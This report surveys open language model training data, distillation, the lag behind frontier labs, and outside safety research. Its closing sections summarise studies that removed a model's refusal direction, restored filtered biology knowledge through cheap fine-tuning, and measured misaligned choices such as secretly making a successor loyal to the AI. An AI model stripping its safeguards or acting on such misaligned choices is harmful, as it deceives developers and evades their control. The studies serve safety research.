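Nvidia's web and code datasets made up 6% of Apertus 1.5's training text in the first two stages of continued pretraining and 22% in the third and final stage, for which developers usually save their best material. Over all three stages, they made up about 8% of the smaller model's text.

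Soofi S, a German-English model funded by Germany's economics ministry, depends on Nvidia far more. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) lists every source behind the model's roughly 27 trillion training tokens. Adding up the paper's figures shows that Nvidia's datasets supplied about four fifths of the text in the first and longest phase. The developers also used Nvidia's published architecture, its training software and 512 of its chips. They give sensible reasons for reusing the architecture: existing software already runs it efficiently, and comparing Soofi S with Nvidia's own model shows the effect of the different data mixture.

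Soofi S was the strongest fully open model in the comparison, scoring 1.5 points above Olmo 3 32B on the English tests and 5.9 points above Apertus 70B on the German ones. Its training text included reworded practice questions from 25 standard benchmarks, and the team disclosed a leak that affected four of those sets, so a small lead is weak evidence that it is the better model. Training took 50 days and about 253,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia B200 chips, which a government could afford but which is well beyond an ordinary university budget.

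High-quality German text is much scarcer than English text. The team repeated its best German web pages more than eight times in the first phase and added machine translations of English pages. Developers working in smaller languages will have even less text to repeat and will depend more on translations, which contain errors.

Nvidia has a commercial reason to keep giving data away, because every group that trains a model needs chips. It could still stop, or change its terms. To download the files in *Nemotron-Pre-Training-Dataset-v1 Release*, a user must share contact details and agree to use the data only for training models. Read literally, that restriction would exclude a researcher who wanted to search the corpus for poisoned pages without training a model.

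Licences can also become hard to follow as datasets build on one another. In *CLIMB*, Diao, Yang and colleagues (2025) made a 400-billion-token corpus called ClimbMix for Nvidia. They sorted documents from Nemotron-CC and a Hugging Face corpus by topic, trained small models on different blends, and used the scores to predict better blends. A copy that the Hugging Face user agentlans posted as *ClimbMix* lists a licence that forbids commercial use. A machine-translated German version is among the sources for Soofi S. A team that wants to release a model for unrestricted use would have to trace such a chain and work out which terms still apply, and whether they apply to a trained model at all.

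### Learning from another model's answers

Rephrasing mostly reuses what web pages say. Distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another, can also transfer abilities that the stronger model learned from private data. Suppose a frontier lab has paid entomologists to write thousands of worked answers about bee diseases. An outside group can ask the lab's model similar questions, collect its answers and reasoning, discard those that fail a check, and train its own model on the rest. If the group has the stronger model's weights, it can also train its own model to match the probabilities the stronger model gives each possible next token, which contain more information than the finished answer.

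Generating answers with a model is much cheaper than paying experts to write them. If an expert takes an hour per answer and costs $100 an hour, 5,000 answers cost $500,000. If a model's answers average 2,000 tokens at $20 per million tokens, 5,000 answers cost $200. The model's answers may well be worse, but the group could check a sample by hand and still save almost all the money.

Training on text from other models has become ordinary, even for Apertus 1.5, which comes from a project founded to reduce dependence on a few providers. In the team's post-training experiments, larger models wrote the reasoning in about a third of the conversations. For a later stage of training the larger Apertus model, the developers collected answers from 24 models and had a Qwen model score them. In a second stage, a Qwen model scored Apertus's own answers. Together, the two stages raised the larger Apertus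 model's average score from 55.3% to 61.2%.

The Apertus project publishes a charter that states how its models should behave. In the final stage of training, the developers used a Qwen model's written criticism of draft answers to teach the smaller Apertus model to follow this charter. They had also tested a version in which Apertus criticized its own answers. That version followed the charter better, winning 73.2% of comparisons instead of 67.4%, but it scored about 3% lower on maths. The developers chose Qwen's criticism, although nobody outside Alibaba can inspect the data that shaped Qwen's judgements.

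Copied reasoning has drawbacks too. In one set of experiments by Xu and colleagues, it raised maths scores by 7 to 18 points when the model was allowed to reason before answering. But it lowered scores on two instruction-following tests by 12 to 14 points, mostly because about a quarter of the model's reasoning repeated endlessly.

Frontier labs have a motive to stop distillation because it lets rivals benefit from their spending on experts. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service forbid customers from using outputs to develop competing models. Much like robots.txt, these terms restrict those who choose to comply. A university that opens an account in its own name is likely to obey them, while a company that conceals its identity by using other people's accounts may not. Academic researchers could then lose the ability to distill the best models while companies that ignore the terms keep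 it.

Users can also lose access to a closed model for reasons unrelated to distillation. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic suspended two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all customers after the American government restricted access by foreign nationals. The restrictions were later lifted. At launch, Fable 5 also passed some requests about biology and cybersecurity to a weaker model, so a group trying to distil its knowledge of those subjects would have got the weaker model's answers to those requests.

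*Project Greenhouse* (Lin, Sharifymoghaddam et al., 2026), which recounts these events, points out that if access to a model ends, a project that collected the model's answers once and saved them can continue, but one that needs the model to score every step of training has to stop. Downloaded open-weight models avoid this problem because the developer can't take back a copy. This is probably one reason Apertus relies on Qwen.

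### A search model built with eight chips

Project Greenhouse, at the University of Waterloo in Canada, studies how much a small group can do without another developer's pretrained model. Its first product, Gaggle, takes a question and 100 search results, scores each result for relevance, and ranks the best ones first.

The team pretrained a 3.3-billion-parameter model from scratch in one pass over the ClimbMix corpus. This took about 1,600 H100 hours, which would cost $3,200 at $2 an hour and take a little over eight days on a server with eight H100s. They then trained the model further on about 250,000 examples of questions with relevant and irrelevant passages, which needed only one or two GPUs.

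The scores below measure how well each system orders its top ten results, where 1 is a perfect ranking. The last row gives the best possible score with the 100 results supplied.

| System | Web search tests | Seven other collections |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search alone | 0.393 | 0.398 |
| Qwen3-Reranker 8B | 0.605 | 0.541 |
| Gaggle 3B | 0.641 | 0.547 |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.653 | 0.572 |
| Best possible order | 0.789 | 0.735 |

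Gaggle beat a model more than twice its size and came close to a frontier lab's model. It also beat two older 7-billion-parameter models that had learned from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 how to rank results, so a model can do well here without distillation. When Lin and colleagues applied their method to MiniCPM5-2B, another developer's pretrained model, and lowered the learning rate, it did about as well as Gaggle on the web tests and slightly better on the others. They don't claim that starting from scratch is best.

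The result is limited to ranking search results, which is a narrow task. The pretrained model behind Gaggle scored 49% on MMLU, against 73% for Qwen3.5-4B, and the team says it would be unrealistic to compete with a company across general reasoning, coding and science. Ranking suits a small model because the facts are in the search results, so the model only has to match a question about winter feeding, for example, to a passage that answers it.

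A model built "from scratch" this way still depends partly on what other models wrote, although Lin and colleagues say that their method needs no synthetic data or guidance from other developers' models. Nvidia drew ClimbMix from a pool that included rewritten pages, and the makers of the ranking examples had used language models to correct the labels. The team accepts that tracing has to stop somewhere and treats widely used datasets as a fair starting point. That is reasonable for reproducing the work, since anyone can download the same files.

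### Which substitutes go out of date

Models can still learn grammar or history from old text, but not recent events. The substitutes differ in how recent their information is and in what it would take to update them.

| Substitute | Newest knowledge | What an update needs |
|---|---|---|
| Common Pile | late 2024 | Another round of collection |
| Rewritten web pages | The date of the original pages | New pages to rewrite |
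| Distilled answers | The stronger model's latest training data | Access to a newer model |
| Soofi S's licensed newspapers | 2025 | A new or extended licence |
| A small model with a search engine | The date of the search index | Access to a current index |

The Common Pile's text ends at a fixed date, but the corpus is relatively easy to update because governments, courts, Wikipedia's editors and open-access journals keep publishing under the same terms. A site that blocks crawlers can't withdraw an open licence from copies people already hold. Updates would need funding but not publishers' agreement. They would still lack most daily news, because few news sites use open licences.

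Rewriting adds no knowledge. A model trained on ten versions of a 2022 page about a programming library may learn the library better than it would from one version, but it still learns the 2022 release. The rewriting model might add newer facts from its own training, but the developer can't check those against the page. Answers distilled from a stronger model can be more recent than anything in a public archive if that model is new. However, their information about recent events is second-hand and includes that model's mistakes, and developers can use this source only as long as the model's owner allows it.

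Soofi S is the clearest case of a fully open project getting recent journalism. Its developers licensed text from Genios, a commercial archive, covering 916 German newspapers and trade publications from 2010 to 2025. The 193 million articles contain 57.6 billion words and made up 1.3% of the first training phase. Droste and colleagues can't republish the articles, a small loss of openness that the developers accepted to get the text. They publish statistics about the archive and estimate that outsiders could rebuild about 99% of the data mixture. A national ministry funded the project, but they don't give the price of the license.

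A search engine can instead give the model recent pages when somebody asks a question. For many uses, a small model with good search results will be more helpful than a larger one trained on last year's web. Access restrictions still apply, because building a search index also requires crawling the pages. A university that can't crawl a newspaper has to rent access to an index from a company that can.

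## How far open-weight and fully open models trail the frontier

"Replicating" a frontier model can mean matching its capabilities by any method, rebuilding it from a published recipe, or copying its behaviour by training on its answers, which is called distillation. Matching a frontier model from scratch takes a large supply of good text, including recent text if the model has to know about recent events. Rebuilding takes the original corpus, including its junk, so it depends on whether the old files still exist and hardly at all on how clean the web is today. Distillation takes access to the model's answers and a pretrained model to start from, but few new web pages.

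A more contaminated and restricted web should therefore most harm teams that try to match the frontier from scratch. Published estimates of how far open models lag measure only capability, so they don't distinguish between models trained from scratch and those trained partly on a rival model's outputs.

### The lag in months

From 1 January to 28 May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the frontier by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model available and measured the time since the most recent date on which no model had been significantly better.

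Epoch AI used a generous test. It resampled the benchmark results many times and treated an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. When Epoch required a higher score outright, the lag grew to six months. For example, Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6. That was above GPT-5 but below the 153.5 of Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had released in November 2025. On those scores, Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind at release.

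An earlier Epoch AI analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found an average lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points. The 2026 gap was 8 points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), so it is unclear whether the gap grew.

Another method measures the time between a closed model first passing a given benchmark score, such as 40%, and an open-weight model passing the same score. Across 17 benchmarks, this gave a lag of 4–6 months on those with public questions and 8–10 months on those with private questions. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private figure is probably closer to the truth. It might be somewhat too high, though, because testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, whose versions sometimes perform worse than the original.

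Nathan Lambert, who works on the Olmo models, reached a similar figure from experience. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (2026), he put the gap at about six months and expected it to stay between six and nine months.

Several groups have measured the lag in cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Lyptus Research estimated 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model for cyber tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists both this result and a seven-month lag in reasoning about photographs of furniture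 assembly.

| Estimate | What it covers | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to October 2025 | General index | 3 |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General index | 4, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Comparison of 17 benchmarks | Public questions | 4–6 |
| Comparison of 17 benchmarks | Private questions | 8–10 |
| Lambert, February 2026 | Overall judgement | about 6 |
| UK AI Security Institute, 2026 | Cyber tasks | 4–7 |
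| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Cyber tasks | 5.7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber tasks | 6–7 |

### Models that labs keep to themselves

All of these estimates compare models that somebody outside the lab could test. Labs have a model for some time before they release it, and open-weight developers do too. If labs typically finish a model *a* months before release and open-weight developers finish theirs *b* months before release, then

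$$\text{true lag} = \text{measured lag} + a - b.$$

With a measured lag of four months, a lab that waits three months and an open-weight developer that waits one, the true lag is six months. (The waiting times are invented.)

Epoch AI notes that leading labs sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, and that its index covers only models with enough public results. In November 2026, OpenAI released measurements of how well its models predict text. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that an unreleased internal model was well ahead of GPT-6.2 in these measurements. The lag behind labs' private models is therefore longer than the table suggests, though outsiders can't tell by how much.

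### Why the open-weight lag says little about universities

The best open-weight models in Epoch AI's 2026 data come from the Chinese companies Moonshot, Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Universities appear as partners. For example, Tsinghua University shares credit for Z.ai's GLM-4.6, and the University of California, Berkeley, for Vicuna, a 2023 chatbot adapted from Meta's Llama.

Such companies can run their own crawlers, buy private data and learn from their users' chats. They can also distil closed models, which Lambert thinks is a large part of how they keep up. The four-month lag therefore measures how far well-funded companies trail the frontier, and a university with a $500,000 grant could be years behind without changing that figure.

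Academic researchers can download an open-weight model on the day it appears, so their lag in using models is the same as the open-weight lag, provided they have the hardware to run them. Small models take longer to catch up. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year. Building a comparable model is much harder. The performance of fully open models is a better guide to researchers' lag in building them, since the developers of fully open models have to work with data they can publish or at least describe.

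Fully open models trail open-weight ones by a wide margin, though fewer estimates give the lag in months. The better of the two Comma models, from June 2025, only matched Llama 2, which Meta had released 23 months earlier. Apertus 1.5 is far behind Qwen3.5 on factual knowledge but close to it on general language tests, so the size of the gap depends heavily on the test. Lambert argues against averaging the Olmo models' scores because an average can hide one test on which a model does very differently from its rivals.

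### Which models outsiders can rebuild

In *What Carries Forward?*, Ul Islam and Zaman (2026) examined how much developers disclose about pretraining. They scored 41 releases from 17 model families on 24 criteria from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, such as whether the developer names its data sources or reports the computing power it used. A language model made the first pass through the documents, and both researchers then checked every score.

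| | 27 open-weight releases | 14 reproducible releases |
|---|---|---|
| Average criteria met, out of 24 | 5.2 | 16.1 |
| Range | 1–10 | 14–18 |
| Gave enough information to replicate the data | 0 | 14 |
| Gave access to the training code | 0 | 14 |

The difference is partly a matter of definition, because the researchers classed a release as reproducible if its developer had shared substantial data and code. The more informative result is that nobody outside the companies can rebuild any of the 27 open-weight models, however clean or open the web is. Developers disclosed how much text they used for 23 of these models, but adequately explained how they got it for only five.

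Disclosure is also getting worse in some model families. The report on Meta's first Llama named the sources of the model's training text and gave the proportion from each, whereas later Llama reports describe only broad categories. DeepSeek's score fell from 6 for its early models to 3 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Scores fell in 11 of 24 comparisons between one release and the next, and rose in 6.

Even among the 14 reproducible releases, none gave a full breakdown of languages, although a researcher could work one out from the data. Olmo 3 scored 17, the same as Olmo 2, but lost credit on its reporting of the computing power used in the final run and the other models it depended on.

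This secrecy makes it hard to say why the leading models are better. If Qwen's developers published their corpus, an academic group could train one small model on it and another on FineWeb, then compare their scores to see how much difference the data makes. Without the corpus, researchers have to infer the causes from compute figures and indirect experiments.

### The compute divide

Researchers measure training compute in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. For a standard model it is roughly

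$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and adjusting the parameters afterwards takes about four more. Olmo 3, with 32 billion parameters and 5.9 trillion tokens, comes to 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The next table uses this formula for the two fully open models and Epoch AI's estimates for the others. Epoch AI calls its GPT-5 and Grok 4 figures speculative. The last row assumes that a university spends a whole $500,000 grant renting H100 chips at $2 an hour and uses them as efficiently as Olmo 3's developers did.

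| Model | Type | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | Closed | 5 × 10²⁶ | 440 times |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Closed | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 58 times |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | Open-weight | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 5 times |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Open-weight | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 4 times |
| Apertus 1.0 70B | Fully open | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 6 times |
| Olmo 3 32B | Fully open | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 1 |
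| A $500,000 grant | | 2 × 10²³ | 0.2 times |

A university with that grant could afford about 1/300 of GPT-5's estimated training compute, even if it got perfectly clean web data for free.

However, compute alone doesn't determine the ranking. Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 used 11 to 16 times less compute than GPT-5, and their developers were only months behind the frontier. American export rules limit the AI chips Chinese companies can buy, which probably explains some of the difference in compute, but so far the effect on capability looks modest. Lambert had expected the American labs' far larger resources to give them a clearer lead. He suggests that performance may improve by only a similar amount each time compute is multiplied, so labs that spend far more end up only slightly ahead.

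Apertus's lag is harder to explain by compute, since the 70-billion-parameter version used about as much as Kimi K2.5 but trails Qwen3.5 badly. It also spread its training over more than 1,000 languages, which left less for the English, maths and code that most benchmarks test. Like Apertus, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from July 2024, suggests that knowing how to use compute matters a great deal. Epoch AI estimates that it used nine times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3.2, yet it scored about 128 on the index, while DeepSeek's model, released 16 months later, scored 146. The two scores come from different editions of the index, so the difference is approximate.

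Acquiring that knowledge takes compute too, because researchers have to try out ideas before the final run. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this:

$$\text{software progress} \propto L^{0.55}\,K^{0.45},$$

where *L* is research labour and *K* is the compute available for experiments. By this formula, a group with as many researchers as a lab but a hundredth of the compute would progress about one eighth as fast. The formula describes progress within a lab, so for universities it is only an illustration. They can read papers and reuse published code, and this saves them many of the experiments.

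### OpenAI's falling pretraining loss

If machine-written pages and crawler blocks were seriously hurting frontier labs, their new models should be improving more slowly at predicting text. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published figures on this for 13 models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). After pretraining, each model was tested on the same text from the company's own code, which OpenAI had kept out of training. Pachocki argues that developers should use such measurements to set shared safety limits.

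Cotra, Denain and Cunningham analysed the figures for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). They fitted separate straight lines before and after a break in February 2026. The loss, which is lower when a model predicts better, fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and 0.156 a year after it, seven times as fast. Assuming natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2% a year before the break and 14% a year after it. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an AI-written summary on a Swedish news site, puts the speed-up at four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

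OpenAI's pretraining therefore improved fastest in 2026, when the web held more machine-written text than ever and more sites blocked crawlers. The decline of the web didn't stop the company from improving its pretraining. But the test can't show whether that decline harmed the models' knowledge of news or medicine, because a model could get better at predicting OpenAI's code by training on more code.

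The flat years before 2026 may have a simpler explanation than a data shortage. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.2 scored about the same on this measure as GPT-4, a model nearly three years older. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a pseudonymous commenter on the forum LessWrong, says that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and then applied two years of research at once along with much more compute. An OpenAI executive similarly described the model released around the time of the break as two years of research coming to fruition.

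OpenAI's models still became far more capable during the flat years. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, a later model that reasons before answering. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a capability index and o3 scored 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for succeeding. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the frontier began to advance almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when labs turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

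This is strong evidence against problems with web data as the cause of the gap that opened in those years. Reinforcement learning depends on chips, training environments and automatic checks of the answers. An academic group with access to every newspaper would still have lacked the chips and training environments.

The loss figures have weaknesses. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz adds that the sample of held-out text was small, and that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may distort the comparison. Techkoll reports that neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's shows a matching jump in 2026. The loss of Anthropic's models also seems to have fallen faster that year, but less clearly.

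If pretraining has become a major source of progress again, the quality of a lab's training text could matter more from now on than it did from 2023 to 2025.

### Does the gap look like a data gap?

Data matters for pretraining in general. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one public training recipe and one public corpus from each year between 2019 and 2025. They trained small models on different combinations and compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Switching from the 2019 corpus to the 2025 one improved scores as much as a 12-fold increase in compute, while switching from the oldest recipe to the newest improved them as much as a 3.7-fold increase. The two improvements were mostly independent.

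These gains came from public corpora. The 2019 corpus had about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and the 2025 one drew on crawls of the whole web and used a trained classifier to select the best pages. Public data became much more useful while the web itself was getting worse, because people collected more data and filtered it better.

The result also allows a rough estimate of how much a better private corpus might help. A 12-fold gain over six years is about 1.5-fold a year, so if a frontier lab's web corpus were two years ahead of the public ones, the lead would be worth 2.3 times as much compute. That is far less than GPT-5's estimated 58-fold advantage over Olmo 3. However, Patel and Han's largest runs used about 1/100,000 of Olmo 3's compute, and they suspect that careful selection matters less for large models, which have room to learn from mediocre text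 too. Large models also need more text. Epoch AI found that the amount of training data per active parameter in open-weight models had grown about threefold a year since 2022, so losing access to web pages could hurt a large model even if worse filtering would not.

If the decline of the web caused the gap, the gap should be widest in recent and specialist knowledge, because old crawls still cover grammar, history and basic science. It should also have grown since 2023, when chatbot text began to spread and sites began to block AI crawlers.

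The evidence on whether the gap is growing is mixed. Epoch AI's estimate rose from three months to four, which is within the margin of error. In the comparison of 17 benchmarks, the gap was smallest in January 2025, after the first rapid rise in blocking, and has grown since. This could be a delayed effect of the blocks, since models take time to train, or a result of the labs' growing investment in reinforcement learning. The UK AI Security Institute found that the gap in cybersecurity had shrunk. All three results concern companies, which may have obtained the blocked pages anyway.

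The differences between subjects don't fit the data explanation well either. Open-weight models are further behind in cyber tasks and furniture assembly than on the general index, and neither depends much on reading recent news. Apertus trails Qwen3.5 by slightly more on reasoning, maths and code than on factual knowledge. However, Lambert expects open models to stay close in coding, partly because so much code is public on GitHub, which does favour the data explanation. Fan and colleagues also found a small gain from adding blocked medical sites, which suggests that access matters mainly for specialist knowledge.

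On balance, compute and post-training explain the frontier labs' lead over academic researchers better than contaminated and restricted web data does. Private data probably also contributes, but much of it is expert work and user chats that were never on the open web.

A more direct test would ask closed, open-weight and fully open models, without search, about events from each quarter between 2022 and the end of each model's training data. If crawler blocks and machine-written pages are causing the gap, fully open models should do nearly as well as the others on events from 2022 and fall further behind with each later year. If compute is the cause, they should trail by about the same amount in every year.

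## What safety researchers outside the labs can study

Anyone with an account could test what models know about each quarter's news, because that takes only questions and answers, but other work needs much more. Safety researchers study whether a model could help somebody make a weapon, whether it would deceive the people it works for, and how to prevent both. Some of these questions require access to the model's weights (its parameters) or its training text, and others require retraining a model with something changed. The state of the public web matters mainly to research that examines training text or retrains models.

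### Four levels of access

| Access | Example of a study | Why less access would not do |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Recovering training text from closed models | Somebody has to prompt the model |
| Downloadable weights | Deleting a model's tendency to refuse | The change happens inside the model |
| Weights, training data and checkpoints | Adding stories about well-behaved AI late in training | The rest of the training has to stay the same |
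| Means to pretrain | Removing dangerous biology from the corpus | The model must never have learned the removed facts |

Researchers can use a public interface to show that a closed model memorized a passage. Zingg and colleagues cite work that recovered training text this way. A passage they can't recover may still have been in the training data, and prompting can also miss bad behaviour. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models that never misbehaved on standard tests but did when certain cues appeared in the prompt. A tester who can't see the training data has to guess the cues. Companies can also change or withdraw a model, which makes old results hard to repeat. In *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026) advise social scientists to start with small, open models, largely so that others can replicate their findings.

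Researchers with access to a model's weights can study the mechanisms behind its behaviour. Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that a single direction in a model's internal activations controls whether it refuses a request. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) deleted that direction from their own models, which then no longer reliably refused harmful requests. Researchers who could only prompt the models could have found ways around a refusal, but not the mechanism behind it. Neither prompting a model nor examining its activations in this way shows which training text produced the behaviour.

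Checkpoints, copies of a model saved partway through training, make some of that work affordable. *deep ignorance unfiltered*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes a set of 18 models, with 101 checkpoints from the main pretraining stage. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) took one of those checkpoints and repeated only the last 50 billion of 550 billion training tokens, with new text mixed in. A complete run took about 20,000 H100 hours, or $40,000 at $2 an hour, so the last stage would cost about $3,600 in proportion to its share of the tokens. With only the final weights, the team could have added the same text to a finished model but couldn't have held the rest of the training constant.

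Some comparisons require pretraining from scratch on a known corpus. Ordinary open-weight releases don't make this possible: Ul Islam and Zaman found none that disclosed enough to replicate its data. EleutherAI's blog post *Deep Ignorance*, about the study described next, says cost long kept academics and non-profits away from pretraining research. Companies could afford it but had reasons to keep quiet about it, including competition and the risk of copyright suits. Lawsuits over training data therefore reduce what outsiders learn about safety.

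### Filtering dangerous biology out of a corpus

Developers usually add safeguards after pretraining, for example by teaching a model to refuse. Anyone who downloads the weights can remove these safeguards with a little more training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model is harder to misuse if it never learns the dangerous facts.

They built the filter in three steps.

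1. A language model extracted key terms from 24,453 papers on sensitive biology, which gave a blocklist of about 6,000 terms.
2. A program searched more than 400 million documents for those terms. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained fewer than two and passed.
3. In a milder version, a small classifier read the flagged documents from the last stage of training and let the harmless ones back in.

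The blocklist alone is crude, because a beekeeper's page about viral diseases of bees could easily contain two of the terms and be removed. The strict version, which used only the blocklist, removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage and 9.4% in the last. The milder version removed 5.0% in the last stage.

Filtering used less than 1% of the arithmetic operations in a training run, but it occupied 80 H100 chips for a day and a half. That is 2,880 chip hours, about a seventh of the chip hours that Tice and colleagues report for training a model of the same size.

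The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, changing only the training text from one model to the next. They measured dangerous knowledge safely with WMDP-Bio, multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but not itself harmful. A model could score 46% just by picking the longest answer, so they dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone and made a second test in which the model doesn't see the options together.

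The next table compares filtering with circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a finished model's processing of harmful topics.

| Test | Filtered corpus | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Direct questions | Close to guessing | Close to guessing |
| After more training on unrelated text | No change | Knowledge returned |
| After more training on 305 million tokens of relevant biology | Better, but below the unfiltered model | Knowledge returned quickly |
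| With a relevant abstract in the prompt | Nearly as good as the unfiltered model | Still impaired |
| With both the extra training and the abstract | Safeguard failed | Safeguard failed |

General ability barely changed, although EleutherAI mentions a slight loss on a broad knowledge test with the strict filter.

The fourth row shows that filtering does less for models that search the web, because they can still read the information removed from their training data. The team also tried adding deliberately false biology to the training text, hoping to make the facts harder to relearn. This gave no convincing benefit over filtering and often increased the filtered models' scores, perhaps because text that resembled biology helped them guess.

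Filtering resisted tampering far longer than earlier safeguards had, but the tampering is cheap. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that the extra biology training would cost less than $100. They treat that training as enough to restore the lost knowledge, whereas EleutherAI says the filtered models remained noticeably worse. O'Brien and colleagues expect suitable text to be a bigger obstacle than chips. WMDP's makers spent more than $200,000 on text and test questions combined.

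### Building on the public experiment

Later studies made the filter more precise. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. If the beekeeper's page had one sentence on treating allergic reactions to stings, their method would hide the medical words and keep the rest. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu. On medical text, the largest filtered model did only as well as an unfiltered one trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. When whole documents were removed instead, the fraction was about 1/30.

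Rathi works at Anthropic, but the corpus was public and the largest models needed only eight chips, so other groups could build on the method. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, did so at the Swiss university EPFL. They removed medical documents from FineWeb-Edu, then used some of the removed documents to push the model away from medicine during training. In simplified form, the two kinds of update are

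$$\theta \leftarrow \theta-\eta\,\nabla\ell_{\text{kept}}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta+c\,\eta\,\nabla\ell_{\text{medical}},$$

where *θ* is the model's parameters, *η* is the learning rate and *ℓ* is the error in predicting text. The first update reduces the error on the kept text. The second, applied once every 50 steps, increases the error on medical text, and *c* sets its strength.

To measure resistance, they counted how many tokens of medical papers it took to bring each model back to the unfiltered model's level.

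| Model size | Filtering alone | With unlearning after training | With suppression during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million parameters | 0.13 million tokens | 0.17 million | 0.39 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million |

With suppression, the attack on the largest model took 20 times as many tokens as with filtering alone, a clear improvement on a very small number. Two million tokens are about 0.01% of the model's pretraining text, and one H100 would process them in under a minute at the speed of the runs by Tice and colleagues. On medical exam questions, the suppressed model stayed worse than the filtered one throughout the attack. Suppression might matter more if its advantage keeps growing with model size, but Glarou and Jaggi changed its strength for the largest model, so the last step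 of the trend isn't a clean comparison.

Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, tested filtering on models that predict protein sequences instead of words. Developers usually release such models openly, and filtering is their preferred safeguard. The team removed viral proteins from a public database and trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. From the smallest models to the largest, filtered models improved only 36% as much as unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. For other proteins, they improved 99% as much. The effect of filtering therefore increased with model size, but training on the missing protein families restored the lost ability for at most about $80.

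### How text about AI shapes behaviour

The web contains a lot of writing about AI systems that lie, resist being switched off or take over the world. A model trained on it might learn to expect AIs to behave this way, and then do so itself when told that it is an AI. Tice and colleagues tested this with 4,174 short scenarios, each with an acceptable choice and a misaligned one, such as secretly making a successor loyal to the AI instead of its developers.

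They trained versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model on text that differed in what it said about AI. For some versions, about 1% of the training text was stories, articles and lectures written by other models. The table shows how often each version chose the misaligned option before post-training.

| Training text | Scenarios with matching synthetic text | Scenarios without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
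| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Text about misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Text about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The last column matters because the synthetic documents were written around the first set of questions, and the improvement carried over to questions that had no such documents. The improvement also remained after post-training. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model given good examples chose badly 9% of the time, while the ordinary model did so 34% of the time. Adding the good examples lowered scores on general tests by two to four percentage points.

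Still, picking the better of two written options is very different from behaving well during a real task. The method also failed to prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad example makes a model behave badly in general. After post-training, the model given extra text about misbehaving AI was less misaligned than the ordinary one, and nobody has fully explained why.

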